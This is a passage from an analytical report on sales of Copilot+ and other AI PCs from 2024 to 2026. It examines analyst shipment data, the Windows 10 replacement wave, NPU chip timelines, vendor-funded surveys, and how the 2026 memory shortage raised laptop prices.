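Most of the gap between Microsoft's 15% and IDC's 1.9% could come from Microsoft counting only premium laptops. Suppose that one in four laptops sold in the United States was premium-priced and that no Copilot+ PC sold for less. Then 15% of premium laptops would be just under 4% of all laptops. Including desktops and countries where people buy cheaper machines would lower the share further. Nadella picked the part of the market where Copilot+ PCs were bound to have their highest share, since hardly any cheap ones existed yet.

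Figures for wider classes of PC are much higher and even less comparable. Canalys found that 17% of all PCs shipped in 2024 were AI-capable, but Apple made 54% of those, while Lenovo and HP made 12% each. Counterpoint Research's *Over 25% of Laptop PCs Shipped in 2024 Were GenAI Capable* (2025) put the share of laptops at 27%, counting both Copilot+ PCs and machines with Nvidia's RTX 3000 and 4000 graphics chips, which many people buy for games. Copilot+ PCs were only a small fraction of that 27%.

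Even firms that appear to count the same PCs may be counting different ones. Futurum's figures imply an AI PC market of about $11.9 billion in the last quarter of 2024, or about $770 for each of the 15.4 million AI-capable PCs that Canalys counted. But according to Futurum, PCs costing $1,000 or more brought in about four-fifths of the revenue, so it must have counted far fewer machines than Canalys. Apple's share also suggests this, since Apple had 14% of the revenue in Futurum's figures but 45% of the units in Canalys's.

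Canalys's counts can also partly test Mehdi's launch forecast that people would buy more than 50 million AI PCs within 12 months. Makers other than Apple shipped about 15.5 million AI-capable PCs in the second half of 2024. To meet the forecast, they would have needed to ship more than 30 million in the remaining months, about twice the earlier pace.

### Why buyers held back

Marie-Christine Pygott, CONTEXT's senior analyst, said sales started slowly in Europe because the machines cost too much and offered too few uses for the NPU, and because people didn't know what a Copilot+ PC was. She added that some companies avoided the Arm models because of their software.

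Copilot+ PCs cost 57% more than the average notebook in early 2025, according to Business of Tech's *Copilot+ PCs Struggle as Shoppers Say ‘No Thanks’ to AI Upgrades* (2025). At that rate, a buyer who would otherwise spend €700 would pay about €1,100. The difference reflects more than the price of an NPU, because the average notebook includes basic models with less memory and storage than Microsoft requires for a Copilot+ PC, and the early Copilot+ models often had better screens. A customer who wanted those other features anyway paid a much smaller premium for the AI hardware, if any.

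Price and usefulness are hard to separate, because people will pay extra for a feature they want. Futurum's analyst Olivier Blanchard thought most buyers had no reason to pay extra. The popular AI assistants ran in data centres, and anyone could use them through a browser. In a later report, Futurum (2025) estimated that three-quarters of PC buyers were satisfied with "good enough", and it expected PCs below 40 TOPS to remain the larger group, possibly well into 2027.

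This explanation fits what the NPU could do at the time. Slower NPUs could blur the background in video calls, and a chatbot in a browser didn't need an NPU at all. Windows Central's own review of the Surface Pro 11 praised its screen, cameras and battery life but called its AI "underbaked", so people who bought it after reading the review probably weren't buying it for the NPU.

In April 2025, IDC listed demand for on-device AI among the forces supporting the PC market. But by late May, after visiting a trade show in Taiwan and seeing Microsoft's announcements for developers, IDC (2025) wondered whether the lack of big use cases had stalled momentum. Digital Trends' *Sorry, Microsoft — AI isn’t the reason people are buying new laptops* reported that IDC's 2024 research had already concluded that AI PCs were selling because people replace their computers regularly and many new models happened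 to be AI PCs.

The evidence on awareness is weaker. In March and April 2025, nearly a year after the launch, Canalys surveyed companies that resell PCs to businesses and found that 73% knew of Copilot+ PCs. Ordinary shoppers were probably no better informed. Yet only one in three resellers thought AI capabilities mattered in a purchase.

Resellers also affect sales because many small firms buy what their reseller recommends. In a Canalys poll of November 2024, 31% of resellers did not plan to sell any Copilot+ PCs in 2025, and another 34% expected them to make up less than 10% of their PC sales. If a reseller doesn't offer Copilot+ PCs, low sales are weak evidence that its customers don't want them.

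Analysts also blamed conditions unrelated to AI. Ranjit Atwal of the research firm Gartner said that tariffs and an uncertain market had led customers to put off buying PCs (IT Channel Oxygen's *How many AI PCs are actually being shipped?* (2025)). These conditions could explain low PC sales in general, but they explain a low share for Copilot+ PCs only if buyers worried about money chose cheaper models, which would again make price the reason.

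### What Microsoft and the PC makers answered

Microsoft disputed that adoption was slow. James Howell, its vice president of Windows marketing, told Engadget in 2025 that he had never seen a new category of hardware spread faster, and that adoption was outpacing the usual move from one generation of chips to the next. He declined to give figures, and Microsoft had published no new ones since Nadella's 15%, so outsiders could not check the claim.

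Even if Howell was right, fast adoption alone would not show that people wanted the AI features. Faster NPUs spread as laptop makers adopt the new processors that include them. Kieren Jessop, an analyst at Omdia, speaking of AI-capable PCs in general, told Engadget that customers mostly go out to buy a PC and end up with one that "just so happens to have an NPU". Copilot+ buyers had more of a choice in the first year, because shops still sold plenty of cheaper laptops without a 40-TOPS NPU, and most customers bought one of those.

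Microsoft and Qualcomm responded to the complaint about too few uses by listing software. Nadella named Adobe, CapCut and WhatsApp among the developers building programs for NPUs, and promised that Copilot+ PCs would soon run small versions of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Amon said that more than 50 AI applications were ready for Qualcomm's NPU. The PC makers added their own programs, including Lenovo AI Now, HP AI Companion and Dell Pro AI Studio. These lists show that developers were interested, but not how many people used the programs or whether any would have chosen a different laptop without them.

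Microsoft did not release Recall, the improved Windows search or Click to Do until April 2025, so for most of the first year the main features of Copilot+ PCs were missing or unfinished. Low sales in 2024 are therefore weak evidence that people had no interest in those features. In Europe, Copilot+ PCs' share of AI-capable machines rose after the release, from 9% in the second quarter to 15% in July and August. But CONTEXT attributed the growth to new chip suppliers, a wider choice of models and lower prices, and did not mention the features.

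Dell pointed to a survey in which 62% of IT decision-makers said they would prefer a Copilot+ PC to a regular one. Dell sells these machines, and stating a preference does not commit anyone to a purchase, so the survey is weak evidence of what those companies would buy. HP's chief executive, Enrique Lores, said in August 2025 that AI PCs had reached 25% of HP's sales mix, a quarter earlier than planned. That figure covers all AI PCs and does not separate out Copilot+ PCs.

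Andy Wright of SCC, a British reseller, told IT Channel Oxygen that AI PC sales were slower than Microsoft and PC makers might have expected, but closer to SCC's own forecast. He expected sales to pick up as customers focused more on employee productivity. Nadella told investors that most PCs sold over the next several years would be Copilot+ PCs.

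## Business replacement around the end of Windows 10 support

Companies and public bodies had a reason to buy PCs in 2025 that was unrelated to AI. On 14 October, Microsoft stopped providing free security updates and technical support for Windows 10, which many of their machines still ran. Chip makers were meanwhile putting faster NPUs into ordinary business PCs, so an organisation replacing an old laptop was increasingly likely to receive a Copilot+ PC, even if it had not asked for one.

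### The choices after October 2025

Windows 10 PCs kept working after support ended, but newly discovered security holes would go unpatched. Microsoft's *Windows 10 support has ended on October 14, 2025* lists three options for owners: installing Windows 11 on a PC that meets its requirements, enrolling in Extended Security Updates or replacing the machine. An organisation could choose any of these without buying a PC with an NPU, since Windows 11 doesn't require one.

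Microsoft charges organisations $61 per PC for the first year of extended updates and doubles the price each year, for at most three years. The second year costs $122 and the third $244, for a total of $427. An organisation that joins in the second year must also pay for the first, so it saves nothing by waiting. The updates fix serious security problems but don't include new features or general technical support.

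For an organisation with 1,000 old PCs, the first year of Windows 10 Extended Security Updates costs $61,000, far less than 1,000 new laptops, and gives it time to spread out its purchases. Three years of updates cost $427,000, or $427 per PC. That is about 70% of the price of the cheapest Copilot+ PCs of 2025, and the organisation still has its old machines at the end.

Home users got easier terms than businesses. They could pay $30 or enrol for free, and Microsoft later extended their cover to October 2027 without changing the commercial programme, according to Licensing School's *Windows 10 ESUs for consumers*. Businesses therefore faced more pressure to replace machines.

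### How far the deadline raised shipments

Manufacturers shipped 75.8 million PCs in the third quarter of 2025, 9.4% more than a year earlier, according to IDC's *PC Shipments Accelerate in Q3 Signaling Steady Refresh of Existing Installed Base* (2025). Jean Philippe Bouchard, a research vice-president at IDC, attributed the strong year to the move to Windows 11 and the need to replace ageing machines. Gartner (2025) counted fewer PCs but reported similar growth and gave the same main reason.

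| Period | IDC | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 75.8 million, up 9.4% | 69.9 million, up 8.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 76.4 million, up 9.6% | 71.5 million, up 9.3% |
| All of 2025 | 284.7 million, up 8.1% | 270.2 million, up 9.1% |

This was more than Gartner had expected. In July, Gartner (2025) forecast growth of only 2.4% for the year, with shipments levelling off in the second half. It had noticed that many organisations were installing Windows 11 on their existing PCs instead of buying new ones.

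Other factors also affected shipments in 2025. Expected import tariffs had pulled North American demand into the first half of the year, so Gartner found growth of just 1.6% there in the third quarter, even though the Windows 10 deadline was the same everywhere. In Japan, a programme to equip schools added to the demand from replacing Windows 10 machines. *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026) reported that buyers and makers stocked up in the fourth quarter before an expected rise in memory prices. Some of those PCs were probably still in warehouses at the end of the year.

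Many machines were also due for replacement because of their age. Intel (2026) reports that businesses keep a PC for four years on average, so those bought for home working in 2020 and 2021 reached that age in 2024 and 2025. The deadline set a date for replacements that IT departments would mostly have made within a year or two anyway.

### The share of AI PCs doubled

Gartner estimated that AI PCs would rise from about 15% of shipments in 2024 to 31% in 2025. This is the wider class of AI-capable PCs, Macs included, as Gartner (2024) defines it. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) broke down the estimate by type of PC:

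| Share of shipments that were AI PCs | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 19.4% | 35.7% | 58.7% |
| Desktops | 3.8% | 16.4% | 42.1% |
| All PCs | 15.6% | 31.0% | 54.7% |

Shipments of Windows AI PCs grew faster than AI PC shipments overall. Gartner put AI PC shipments at 38 million in 2024 and 78 million in 2025, and Apple shipped about 23 million Macs in 2024 and 25 million in 2025. If nearly all the Macs had an NPU, shipments of other AI PCs more than tripled, from about 15 million to 53 million.

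Most of that growth replaced shipments of PCs without an NPU, as one would expect when makers update their models. AI PC shipments rose by about 40 million in 2025, while the whole market grew by less than 23 million in the count Gartner (2026) published in January. Shipments of other PCs must therefore have fallen by roughly 17 million. These figures are approximate because Gartner estimated AI PC shipments before the year was over, but the fall is too large for rounding to explain.

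The AI PC category grew more slowly than Gartner forecast in September 2024, when it expected 114 million AI PCs in 2025, or 43% of the market. Gartner's Ranjit Atwal blamed tariffs and market uncertainty, but that explanation seems weaker now because the overall market went on to beat Gartner's expectations by a wide margin.

In Europe, AI-capable models made up 46% of notebooks sold through commercial channels and 29% of those sold through consumer channels, according to CONTEXT figures that IT Channel Oxygen reported in September 2025. But only 15% of AI-capable notebooks in Europe were Copilot+ PCs, partly because of the chips Intel offered to businesses that year.

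### How 40-TOPS chips reached ordinary business models

Intel began 2025 with one business chip that met Microsoft's Copilot+ standard, the Core Ultra 200V. It has a 48-TOPS NPU, and PC makers planned more than 30 business laptops around it, according to CRN's *Intel Slugs AMD, Qualcomm With Core Ultra 200V Chips For Commercial Laptops* (2025). These laptops were thin and light, and the chip came with 32 GB of memory built into its package.

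In March 2025, Intel added four more lines for businesses, the 200U, 200H, 200HX and 200S, for machines ranging from light laptops to workstations (Intel, 2025). It marketed all of them as "AI PCs". They have NPUs, but much slower ones, and TechFinitive's *Intel expands Core Ultra 200 Series of chips to bring AI* (2025) warned buyers that not every family met the Copilot+ criteria. A laptop with a 200H chip that a company ordered in 2025 therefore counted as an AI PC in Gartner's figures but was not a Copilot+ PC.

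Copilot+ desktops arrived later than laptops. In March 2026, AMD (2026) announced what it called the first desktop processors to support Copilot+ features, for PCs that HP and Lenovo would sell from the second quarter. Gartner had found that replacement around the Windows 10 deadline was especially strong in desktops. Many organisations therefore bought many of their desktops just before standard models with a fast enough NPU became available. On a four-year cycle, those machines will stay in use until about 2029.

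| Chips for business PCs | On sale | NPU rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X Elite and X Plus | Mid-2024 | 45 TOPS |
| AMD Ryzen AI PRO 300 (laptops) | By January 2025 | 40 TOPS or more |
| Intel Core Ultra 200V | January 2025 | 48 TOPS |
| Intel Core Ultra 200U, 200H, 200HX, 200S | March 2025 | Below 40 TOPS |
| Intel Core Ultra Series 3 | March 2026 | Up to 50 TOPS |
| AMD Ryzen AI PRO 400 (laptops) | 2026 | Up to 60 TOPS |
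| AMD Ryzen AI PRO 400 (desktops) | Second quarter of 2026 | Up to 50 TOPS |
| Intel Core Series 3 | April 2026 | Below 40 TOPS |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite | 2026 | 80 TOPS or more |

The biggest change for businesses came on 31 March 2026, when PCs with Intel's Core Ultra Series 3 went on sale. Intel counted more than 125 designs, about four times as many as it had announced for the 200V. Intel (2026) lists a 50-TOPS NPU for the top models, and its brief for IT departments says every chip in the series has the new NPU design. IT departments no longer had to pick a special premium line to get a fast NPU, because the new version of their usual laptop probably had one.

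AMD's business chips are largely its consumer chips with added security, remote management and guarantees of stability, according to Windows Central. The top laptop model, the Ryzen AI 9 HX PRO 475, has a 60-TOPS NPU. Qualcomm rates the NPU of its Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme at 80 TOPS, up from 45 in the first generation, and advertises a business laptop, the HP EliteBook X G2q, with up to 85 TOPS.

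Arm chips still have a minority of this market. Gartner expected x86 chips to power 71% of business AI laptops in 2025 and Arm chips 24%. Because most businesses preferred x86, when they could adopt Copilot+ PCs depended largely on Intel's and AMD's release schedules.

Some new business PCs still don't meet Microsoft's Copilot+ requirement of an NPU that reaches at least 40 TOPS. In April 2026, Intel (2026) launched the cheaper Core Series 3, without "Ultra" in its name, for small businesses, schools and home users. Intel advertises "up to 40 platform TOPS", but this figure adds together the speeds of the NPU, the graphics unit and the CPU, so the NPU alone must be below 40. More than 70 designs will use these chips, and a small firm could easily mistake one for a Copilot+ PC because the advertised number is the same as Microsoft's.

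The slower chips of 2025 may also remain on sale for some time, because large organisations like to order the same model for years. Intel promises them no hardware changes for up to nine quarters on some chips, which would run until mid-2027 if counted from March 2025.

### Why organisations might choose local AI

Privacy is the most obvious reason for a business to want AI that runs on the PC. AMD argues that employees can use an assistant without sensitive data leaving the device. In 2026 HP announced such an assistant, HP IQ, which uses a 20-billion-parameter model to answer questions about files on the user's machine (TechFinitive's *Intel announces 125+ commercial laptop designs* (2026)).

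HP IQ also shows that local AI depends on memory as well as the NPU. At four bits per weight, 20 billion weights take up 10 GB. On a Copilot+ PC with the minimum 16 GB of memory, that would leave 6 GB for Windows, the browser and everything else. For a company that wants to run models of this size, a laptop's memory matters more than whether its NPU reaches 50 or 80 TOPS.

Local AI could also save money, because a cloud provider may charge for each request, while running a model on a laptop the company already owns costs only a little electricity. The savings depend on whether the local model does the job well enough. In January 2026, Gartner analyst Rishi Padhi said most AI features on PCs, including local inference, had yet to deliver significant productivity gains compared with cloud AI.

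Padhi nevertheless thought that many organisations wanted AI PCs so that they would be ready for later software. A laptop bought in late 2025 will normally stay in use until late 2029, and Gartner expects AI PCs to be the norm by then. If a suitable NPU adds $100 to the price, it costs about $2 a month per employee over four years. Even a modest chance of useful software by 2028 would justify that expense to an IT manager who is unenthusiastic about local AI. Organisations that buy for this reason do prefer the hardware, but they might not use the NPUs for years.

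IT departments may also find uses for the NPU on the laptops of employees who never open an AI feature. According to CRN's *Intel Exec*, Intel's new business chips come with a tool that can use the NPU or graphics unit to help fix faults on a PC, and a detection system that lets security programs move their work there.

### Why replacement may explain most of the sales

The simpler explanation is that organisations were replacing old PCs and the new processors included an NPU. Padhi said that extended updates, tariffs and memory prices had led businesses to prioritise replacing hardware, and that makers promoted AI PCs heavily to capture this demand.

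Intel's sales material fits this account. Its brief for IT departments gives the NPU one of five bullet points on hardware, alongside others on graphics, wireless and docking, and then spends several pages on remote management and security. Intel also promises ten years of security updates in the brief, up from seven. In the CRN interview, Intel's executives based their confidence partly on a service for managing fleets of PCs, which more than 1,400 customers had activated. Intel presumably knows what its business customers ask about, and local AI does not seem to be what they ask about most.

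If replacement was the main cause, total shipments should fall after the deadline, once organisations have replaced their old machines. If demand for local AI was the main cause, organisations should keep buying AI PCs in growing numbers, and pay extra for them, even without a deadline. A rising share of AI PCs would fit both explanations, because that share also rises whenever a new chip with an NPU replaces one without.

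### What the PC makers' figures show

HP has reported its share of AI PCs, in the wider sense, several times, and its explanation has changed along the way:

| HP's quarter to the end of | AI PCs, out of HP's PC shipments | What HP credited |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Over 25% | Windows 11 replacement and AI PC adoption, for its growth in business sales |
| April 2026 | 44% | Partly Windows 11 replacement, for its growth in Asia and Europe |
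| October 2026 | Nearly 60% | Increasingly, customers who want to run AI locally |

The first row comes from HP (2025), and the second from UC Today's *HP Q2 Earnings* and Barchart. Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026) gives the latest share. In Alspach's *HP's AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates* (2026), HP executives said that demand for local AI was growing as PC replacement for Windows 11 wound down, and that AI PC shipments had exceeded their expectations. Their remark about local AI is the most direct support so far for the view that businesses now buy these PCs for what the NPU can do.

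HP's shipment figures suggest a less dramatic change, in which the AI PC share rose mainly because HP shipped far fewer other PCs. Its total PC shipments fell by 29% in the quarter to October 2026, in a year when a memory shortage pushed up prices. If HP had shipped 100 PCs in the same quarter of 2025, and 35 of them were AI PCs (a share between those it reported before and after that quarter), it would have shipped 71 a year later, of which about 42 were AI PCs. AI PC shipments would have grown by a fifth, while shipments of other PCs would have fallen from 65 to 29.

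Growth of a fifth in a shrinking market may partly reflect demand for local AI. But Intel's Core Ultra Series 3 also arrived during this period and put a faster NPU into many of the models that HP's business customers normally buy.

Revenue is a poor guide to how many PCs businesses bought. HP's commercial PC revenue rose by 23% in that quarter, but revenue per PC across the division rose by about 60%, so HP could have sold fewer PCs to businesses and still reported strong commercial growth. A quarter earlier, revenue rose by 18% while units fell by 16%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP Inc. Q3 2026* (2026) attributes this to a deliberate shift toward commercial and premium AI machines. If so, HP's own choice of what to sell also raised its AI PC share.

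AI-capable PCs were a small share of sales at both Lenovo, the largest PC maker, and HP before the main replacement wave. Canalys credited each company with 12% of AI-capable PCs in 2024. Combined with Gartner's figures for total shipments, that works out at roughly 8% of Lenovo's PCs and 10% of HP's. Lenovo's total shipments grew by 17.6% in 2025, about twice as fast as HP's, but growth in all PCs doesn't show how many buyers wanted an NPU.

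According to Gartner, Dell's PC shipments fell 3% in the second quarter of 2025, then rose 2.5% in the third and 18.2% in the fourth, when support for Windows 10 ended. Stockpiling ahead of the memory shortage probably explains part of the fourth-quarter increase. Enthusiasm for local AI is a less likely cause, since it would have had to appear quite suddenly that autumn.

### Surveys of business buyers and who paid for them

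Microsoft paid for the most favourable study. At its Ignite conference in November 2025, the company said that employees with Copilot+ PCs were saving an average of five hours a week. According to a footnote in Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), the figure comes from a study it commissioned from Forrester Consulting, and the benefits are projections for a hypothetical "composite" organisation with 2,000 employees, 80% of whom use Copilot+ PCs within three years.

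Five hours a week for 1,600 people is 8,000 hours, the working time of 200 full-time employees, or a tenth of the company's staff. The study compares Copilot+ PCs with a mixture of conventional Windows 11 and Windows 10 machines, so the estimate may include time that any newer laptop with a faster processor and longer battery life would save, and the study cannot show how much of the saving is due to the NPU. Microsoft also cites the study to support its claim that Copilot+ customers are more satisfied than those with any other Windows device.

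Dell's finding that 62% of IT decision-makers would prefer a Copilot+ PC is also encouraging, but most people would choose the better-equipped of two laptops if price were not mentioned.

Canalys, a research firm that doesn't sell PCs, got a less encouraging result when it surveyed resellers in spring 2025. Only a third thought AI capabilities mattered in a purchase. Resellers talk to many business customers and have little reason to play down a feature that could help them sell more expensive machines. But the survey took place before most of the new chips and features had reached businesses, and it recorded sellers' beliefs about buyers, so it is weak evidence about the market in late 2026.

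A more convincing survey would ask IT departments to choose between two otherwise identical laptops, one with a 40-TOPS NPU and one without, at several price differences. The largest premium they accepted for the NPU would measure its value to them.

### Named deployments

Microsoft's main example of a business customer at Ignite was the clothing company Levi Strauss. It was using Surface Copilot+ PCs with Windows 11, Microsoft's AI agents and device-management software, and Windows 365, which streams a Windows desktop from a data centre. In its post, Microsoft did not say how many of the PCs Levi Strauss had or name any task that runs on their NPUs. Levi Strauss evidently wanted to modernise its technology as a whole, and much of what it adopted runs in the cloud.

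The consulting firm Infosys is a better example of demand for local AI. It was adapting a cloud-based invoice-sorting system to run on PCs, partly to keep sensitive data on the machine. The system uses Windows ML, Microsoft's software for running AI models on a PC's CPU, GPU or NPU, so Infosys's interest in local AI does not necessarily make it a customer for Copilot+ PCs.

Microsoft also began to offer businesses some Copilot+ features without the hardware. At the same conference it previewed streamed Windows 365 desktops with the improved Windows search and Click to Do, two features it had until then promoted as reasons to buy a Copilot+ PC. A Windows 365 subscription also includes up to three years of security updates, at no extra charge, for the Windows 10 PCs that connect to it. An organisation with old laptops could therefore keep them, avoid the $427 per machine and try these features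 before deciding whether its next PCs needed an NPU.

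## Consumer demand and the memory shortage of 2026

Home users had less reason than businesses to replace a PC when Windows 10 support ended, because they could sign up for free security updates. PC makers needed another way to persuade them to upgrade. Dell had promoted AI PCs heavily in early 2025, but a year later it told journalists that consumers were not choosing PCs for their AI.

### What Dell and HP said about their customers

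Dell made the remarks at a briefing ahead of CES 2026, the annual electronics trade show in Las Vegas. Kevin Terwilliger, its head of product, said its message this time was "not AI-first". He said Dell had learned over the past year that consumers were "not buying based on AI", and he thought AI probably confused them more than it helped them understand "a specific outcome". PC Gamer's *Dell's CES 2026 chat was the most pleasingly un-AI briefing I've had* quotes him at length. heise online's *Dell* includes much the same remarks, and that outlet also heard him speak.

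Every product Dell presented had an NPU, so Terwilliger was not announcing a retreat from AI hardware. He gave no survey or sales data for his claim about consumers, but it is fairly credible because Dell sells AI PCs and had no obvious reason to play down interest in them. At the same briefing, Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, spoke of the "un-met promise of AI" and the expectation that it would drive demand.

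In late 2024, Dell executives admitted that customers were moving to AI PCs more slowly than expected. Michael Dell, the company's founder, told Fortune (2024) that he was not concerned, because people usually underestimate how large a wave of replacement will be. The wave came in 2025, but according to Terwilliger, consumers were not buying PCs for AI.

According to heise online, Dell was the only major PC maker to go against the AI trend at the show. HP took a different view in November 2026, when its interim chief executive, Bruce Broussard, attributed its high share of AI PCs to demand for local AI. Alspach reports that he gave three reasons for this demand: the per-token price of cloud AI, security, and latency (the delay before an answer arrives). Broussard said he had heard this from chief information officers and other company executives, while Terwilliger was talking mainly about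 consumers, so both men could be right.

HP reported that it shipped 31% fewer consumer PCs in the quarter to October 2026 than a year earlier, and that its consumer PC revenue fell by 7%. Broussard said that demand had softened late in the quarter as retailers reported slower sales (Ehsan, 2026, *HP Earnings*).

Data on what consumers bought rarely separate Copilot+ PCs from other models. Windows Central's *US PC sales grew in 2025* reports the research firm Omdia's finding that US consumer PC shipments rose 6% to 8.2 million in the last quarter of 2025, the fourth straight quarter of growth. So American consumers were buying more PCs when Dell concluded that they were not buying for AI. In Europe, AI-capable models made up a smaller share of consumer notebooks than of commercial ones in 2025, according to CONTEXT, probably in part because many home users buy cheap laptops with older chips.

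### How data centres raised the price of a laptop

At the same briefing, Clarke warned that the industry was about to enter 2026 with a "pretty significant" memory shortage. PCs need DRAM chips to hold the programs and data in use, and NAND flash chips to store files when the power is off. AI data centres buy huge quantities of both. A server, like a laptop, has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it, but the models that servers run are far larger and are shared by many users.

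Memory makers cannot quickly increase production to meet demand, since a new chip factory takes years to build. As data centres buy more memory, less is left for PCs, and PC makers have to pay more for it. Ehsan puts the gross margin of Micron, a large memory maker, at 87%. At that margin, chips that sell for $100 cost about $13 to make, so the high prices come from scarcity, not production costs. In June, IDC (2026) expected no meaningful relief before the end of 2027.

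HP has disclosed how much this affected its costs. Memory and storage made up 15% to 18% of what it paid for a PC's components at the start of its 2026 financial year, and close to 40% by the last quarter. Take a hypothetical laptop with $500 worth of parts, of which memory and storage account for $80, or 16%. If all the other parts still cost $420, memory and storage must rise to $280 to reach 40% of the total:

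| Cost of parts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and storage | $80 | $280 |
| Everything else | $420 | $420 |
| Total | $500 | $700 |
| Share for memory and storage | 16% | 40% |

Memory and storage now cost 3.5 times as much, and all the parts together cost 40% more. This is only a rough guide to the increase in chip prices, because HP also sold a larger proportion of premium machines, which tend to have more memory.

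A PC maker can absorb the extra cost, charge more, or use cheaper parts. HP says it tries cheaper designs and other suppliers before it raises prices, and Ehsan describes the $699 OmniBook 5 as the first result. Microsoft had raised the prices of its flagship Surface PCs by $500 by mid-2026, according to Windows Central's *PC shipments plunged in early 2026*.

HP expects memory and storage costs to keep rising in its 2027 financial year, though more slowly. It has also said it will stop publishing the share of its component costs that goes to memory and storage, which will make the effect harder for outsiders to track.

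### Why the 16 GB minimum matters

During a memory shortage, manufacturers can make a laptop cheaper by giving it less memory. Windows 11 can run on less than 16 GB, but a Copilot+ PC must have at least 16 GB.

If $64 of the $80 in the example paid for 16 GB of memory and the other $16 for storage, halving the memory to 8 GB would have saved the maker $32. At 3.5 times the original prices, it would save $112. The price difference between a Copilot+ PC and a basic laptop would therefore have grown by $80 before the maker and the shop add their margins, even though the NPU costs no more than it did. On a $700 laptop, that increase could easily decide which model a family buys.

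Pureinfotech's *Microsoft says Windows 11 will use less memory on PCs with 8GB* also notes that laptops with 16 GB of memory now cost makers and consumers more. Ehsan sees a conflict in HP's strategy, because cutting memory protects the company's profit margin but local AI works better with more memory.

The shortage can also help Copilot+ PCs, at least in percentage terms. A maker that cannot get enough memory for all its models has good reason to use what it has in the most profitable ones. IDC said in June that manufacturers were struggling to maintain full product ranges, and Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* cites an earlier IDC warning that budget machines would suffer most. Few of the cheapest laptops are Copilot+ PCs, so when those laptops disappear, Copilot+ PCs make up a larger share of the models that remain.

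### Microsoft's work on 8 GB PCs

In 2026 Microsoft itself introduced cheaper Surface laptops with 8 GB of memory, which Gizmodo pointed out could not count as Copilot+ PCs. In June its Surface buying guide called 8 GB "great for everyday use", including browsing, schoolwork and productivity apps, but said that buyers needed 16 GB or more for Copilot+ features. *Microsoft now says 8GB RAM is fine for Windows 11* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a complaint that Microsoft had spent the previous two years insisting on 16 GB for a good experience. Microsoft's formal minimum for Windows 11 was only 4 GB, but its advertising for Copilot+ PCs had encouraged people to buy more.

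In The Verge's test, an 8 GB Surface Laptop was mostly fine for web browsing, text editing and streaming video, but not for heavier use, according to TechSpot's *Windows 11 bloat proves too much for Microsoft's new 8GB Surface Laptop* (2026).

On 31 July, Microsoft (2026) made "memory optimization for 8GB and above" one of its priorities for Windows for the rest of the year. In October, Pavan Davuluri acknowledged that the rising cost of memory was a reason for this work (Holwerda, 2026). Davuluri reported the results on 3 November in a post titled "Raising the bar for 8 GB Windows 11 PCs".

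*Microsoft makes Windows 11 up to 40% faster on 8GB PCs* (Huculak, 2026) describes changes to how Windows handles memory and background jobs. When memory fills up, Windows either compresses data that programs are not using or moves it to the storage drive. Reading it back from the drive is slow, which is why a browser tab can take a while to reappear. Microsoft improved the compression and the rules for what to move, so Windows can keep up to 2 GB more active data in memory. Windows also holds back background jobs, such as indexing files for search, while someone is using the PC.

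Microsoft claims two main gains over January 2026:

| Claim | How Microsoft measured it |
|---|---|
| Up to 20% more responsive | Data from PCs in use, on actions such as opening Start, Settings or File Explorer |
| Up to 40% faster multitasking | One laptop running 20 browser tabs, a 4K video, large Office files, Outlook and File Explorer |

Both are best cases from Microsoft's own measurements, and the second comes from a single model, an HP OmniBook 3 with a Snapdragon X Plus chip and 8 GB of memory. The chip's NPU is fast enough for a Copilot+ PC, but the laptop has only half the required memory, so an analyst who identified Copilot+ PCs by their chips alone would count it by mistake.

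People without a Copilot+ PC cannot use the features that Microsoft reserves for Copilot+ PCs. These include Recall, Click to Do, an agent in the Settings app that finds or changes a setting the user describes, and automatic super resolution, which sharpens the picture in some games on Snapdragon machines.

Microsoft could in principle allow some of these features on 8 GB machines, but those machines would have little room for a language model. Even a 2 GB model would take up a quarter of their memory, as much as Microsoft's improvements save at best.

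### The fall in PC shipments

IDC counted 3% growth in PC shipments in the first quarter of 2026, much of it from customers who bought early to avoid higher prices. In July, *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026) reported that shipments fell 4.9% in the second quarter, a figure IDC later revised to 3.8%. PC makers' revenue still grew because they raised prices faster than demand dropped.

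Three research firms found that shipments fell by about a fifth in the third quarter. Counterpoint Research put the fall at 21%, according to Kang (2026), in *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026*. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) and Omdia's *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% in 3Q26 as Pull-Forward Demand Subsides* (2026) also give totals:

| Research firm | PCs shipped, third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
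|---|---|---|
| IDC | 62.7 million | −20.1% |
| Omdia | 58.1 million | −21.2% |

The totals differ by 4.6 million, but both imply that makers shipped almost 16 million fewer PCs than a year earlier. IDC calculated its percentage from a revised figure of 78.5 million for the third quarter of 2025, which Silva also gives in *IDC report shows worldwide PC shipments dropped 20.1% in Q3 2026*. IDC first published 75.8 million, and comparing with that number would wrongly give a fall of only 17%. In Omdia's count, desktop shipments fell by 23.5% to 11.7 million and notebook shipments fell by 20.6% to 46.4 million (Telecompaper's *Global PC shipments slump 21% in Q3*).

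Purchases by users probably fell by less than this. Distributors and shops had stocked up before the price rises and spent the third quarter selling those PCs, so they ordered fewer new ones. IDC notes that shipments normally rise from the second quarter to the third, but this time they fell by 9.1%. Counterpoint expects an even larger fall of 27% in the fourth quarter.

Shipments fell after the Windows 10 deadline, as they should have if ordinary replacement drove the sales of 2025. But the memory shortage would have reduced them anyway, which weakens the drop as evidence for the replacement explanation. HP's chief financial officer, Karen Parkhill, said in November that Windows 11 replacement was mostly over, so the demand it had created was running out in the same year that memory prices rose. The shipment totals don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

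### Did businesses hold up better than consumers?

In July, Counterpoint Research (2026) said that higher prices were putting off cost-conscious consumers, while commercial demand remained resilient since organisations were still replacing PCs because of Windows support. A company that needs laptops for new employees cannot easily wait until 2028, whereas a family can often keep its old laptop for another year.

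HP's results for August to October support this in money but hardly at all in machines:

| HP's PCs, compared with a year earlier | Consumer | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Units | −31% | −28% |
| Revenue | −7% | +23% |
| Revenue per PC (calculated) | about +35% | about +71% |

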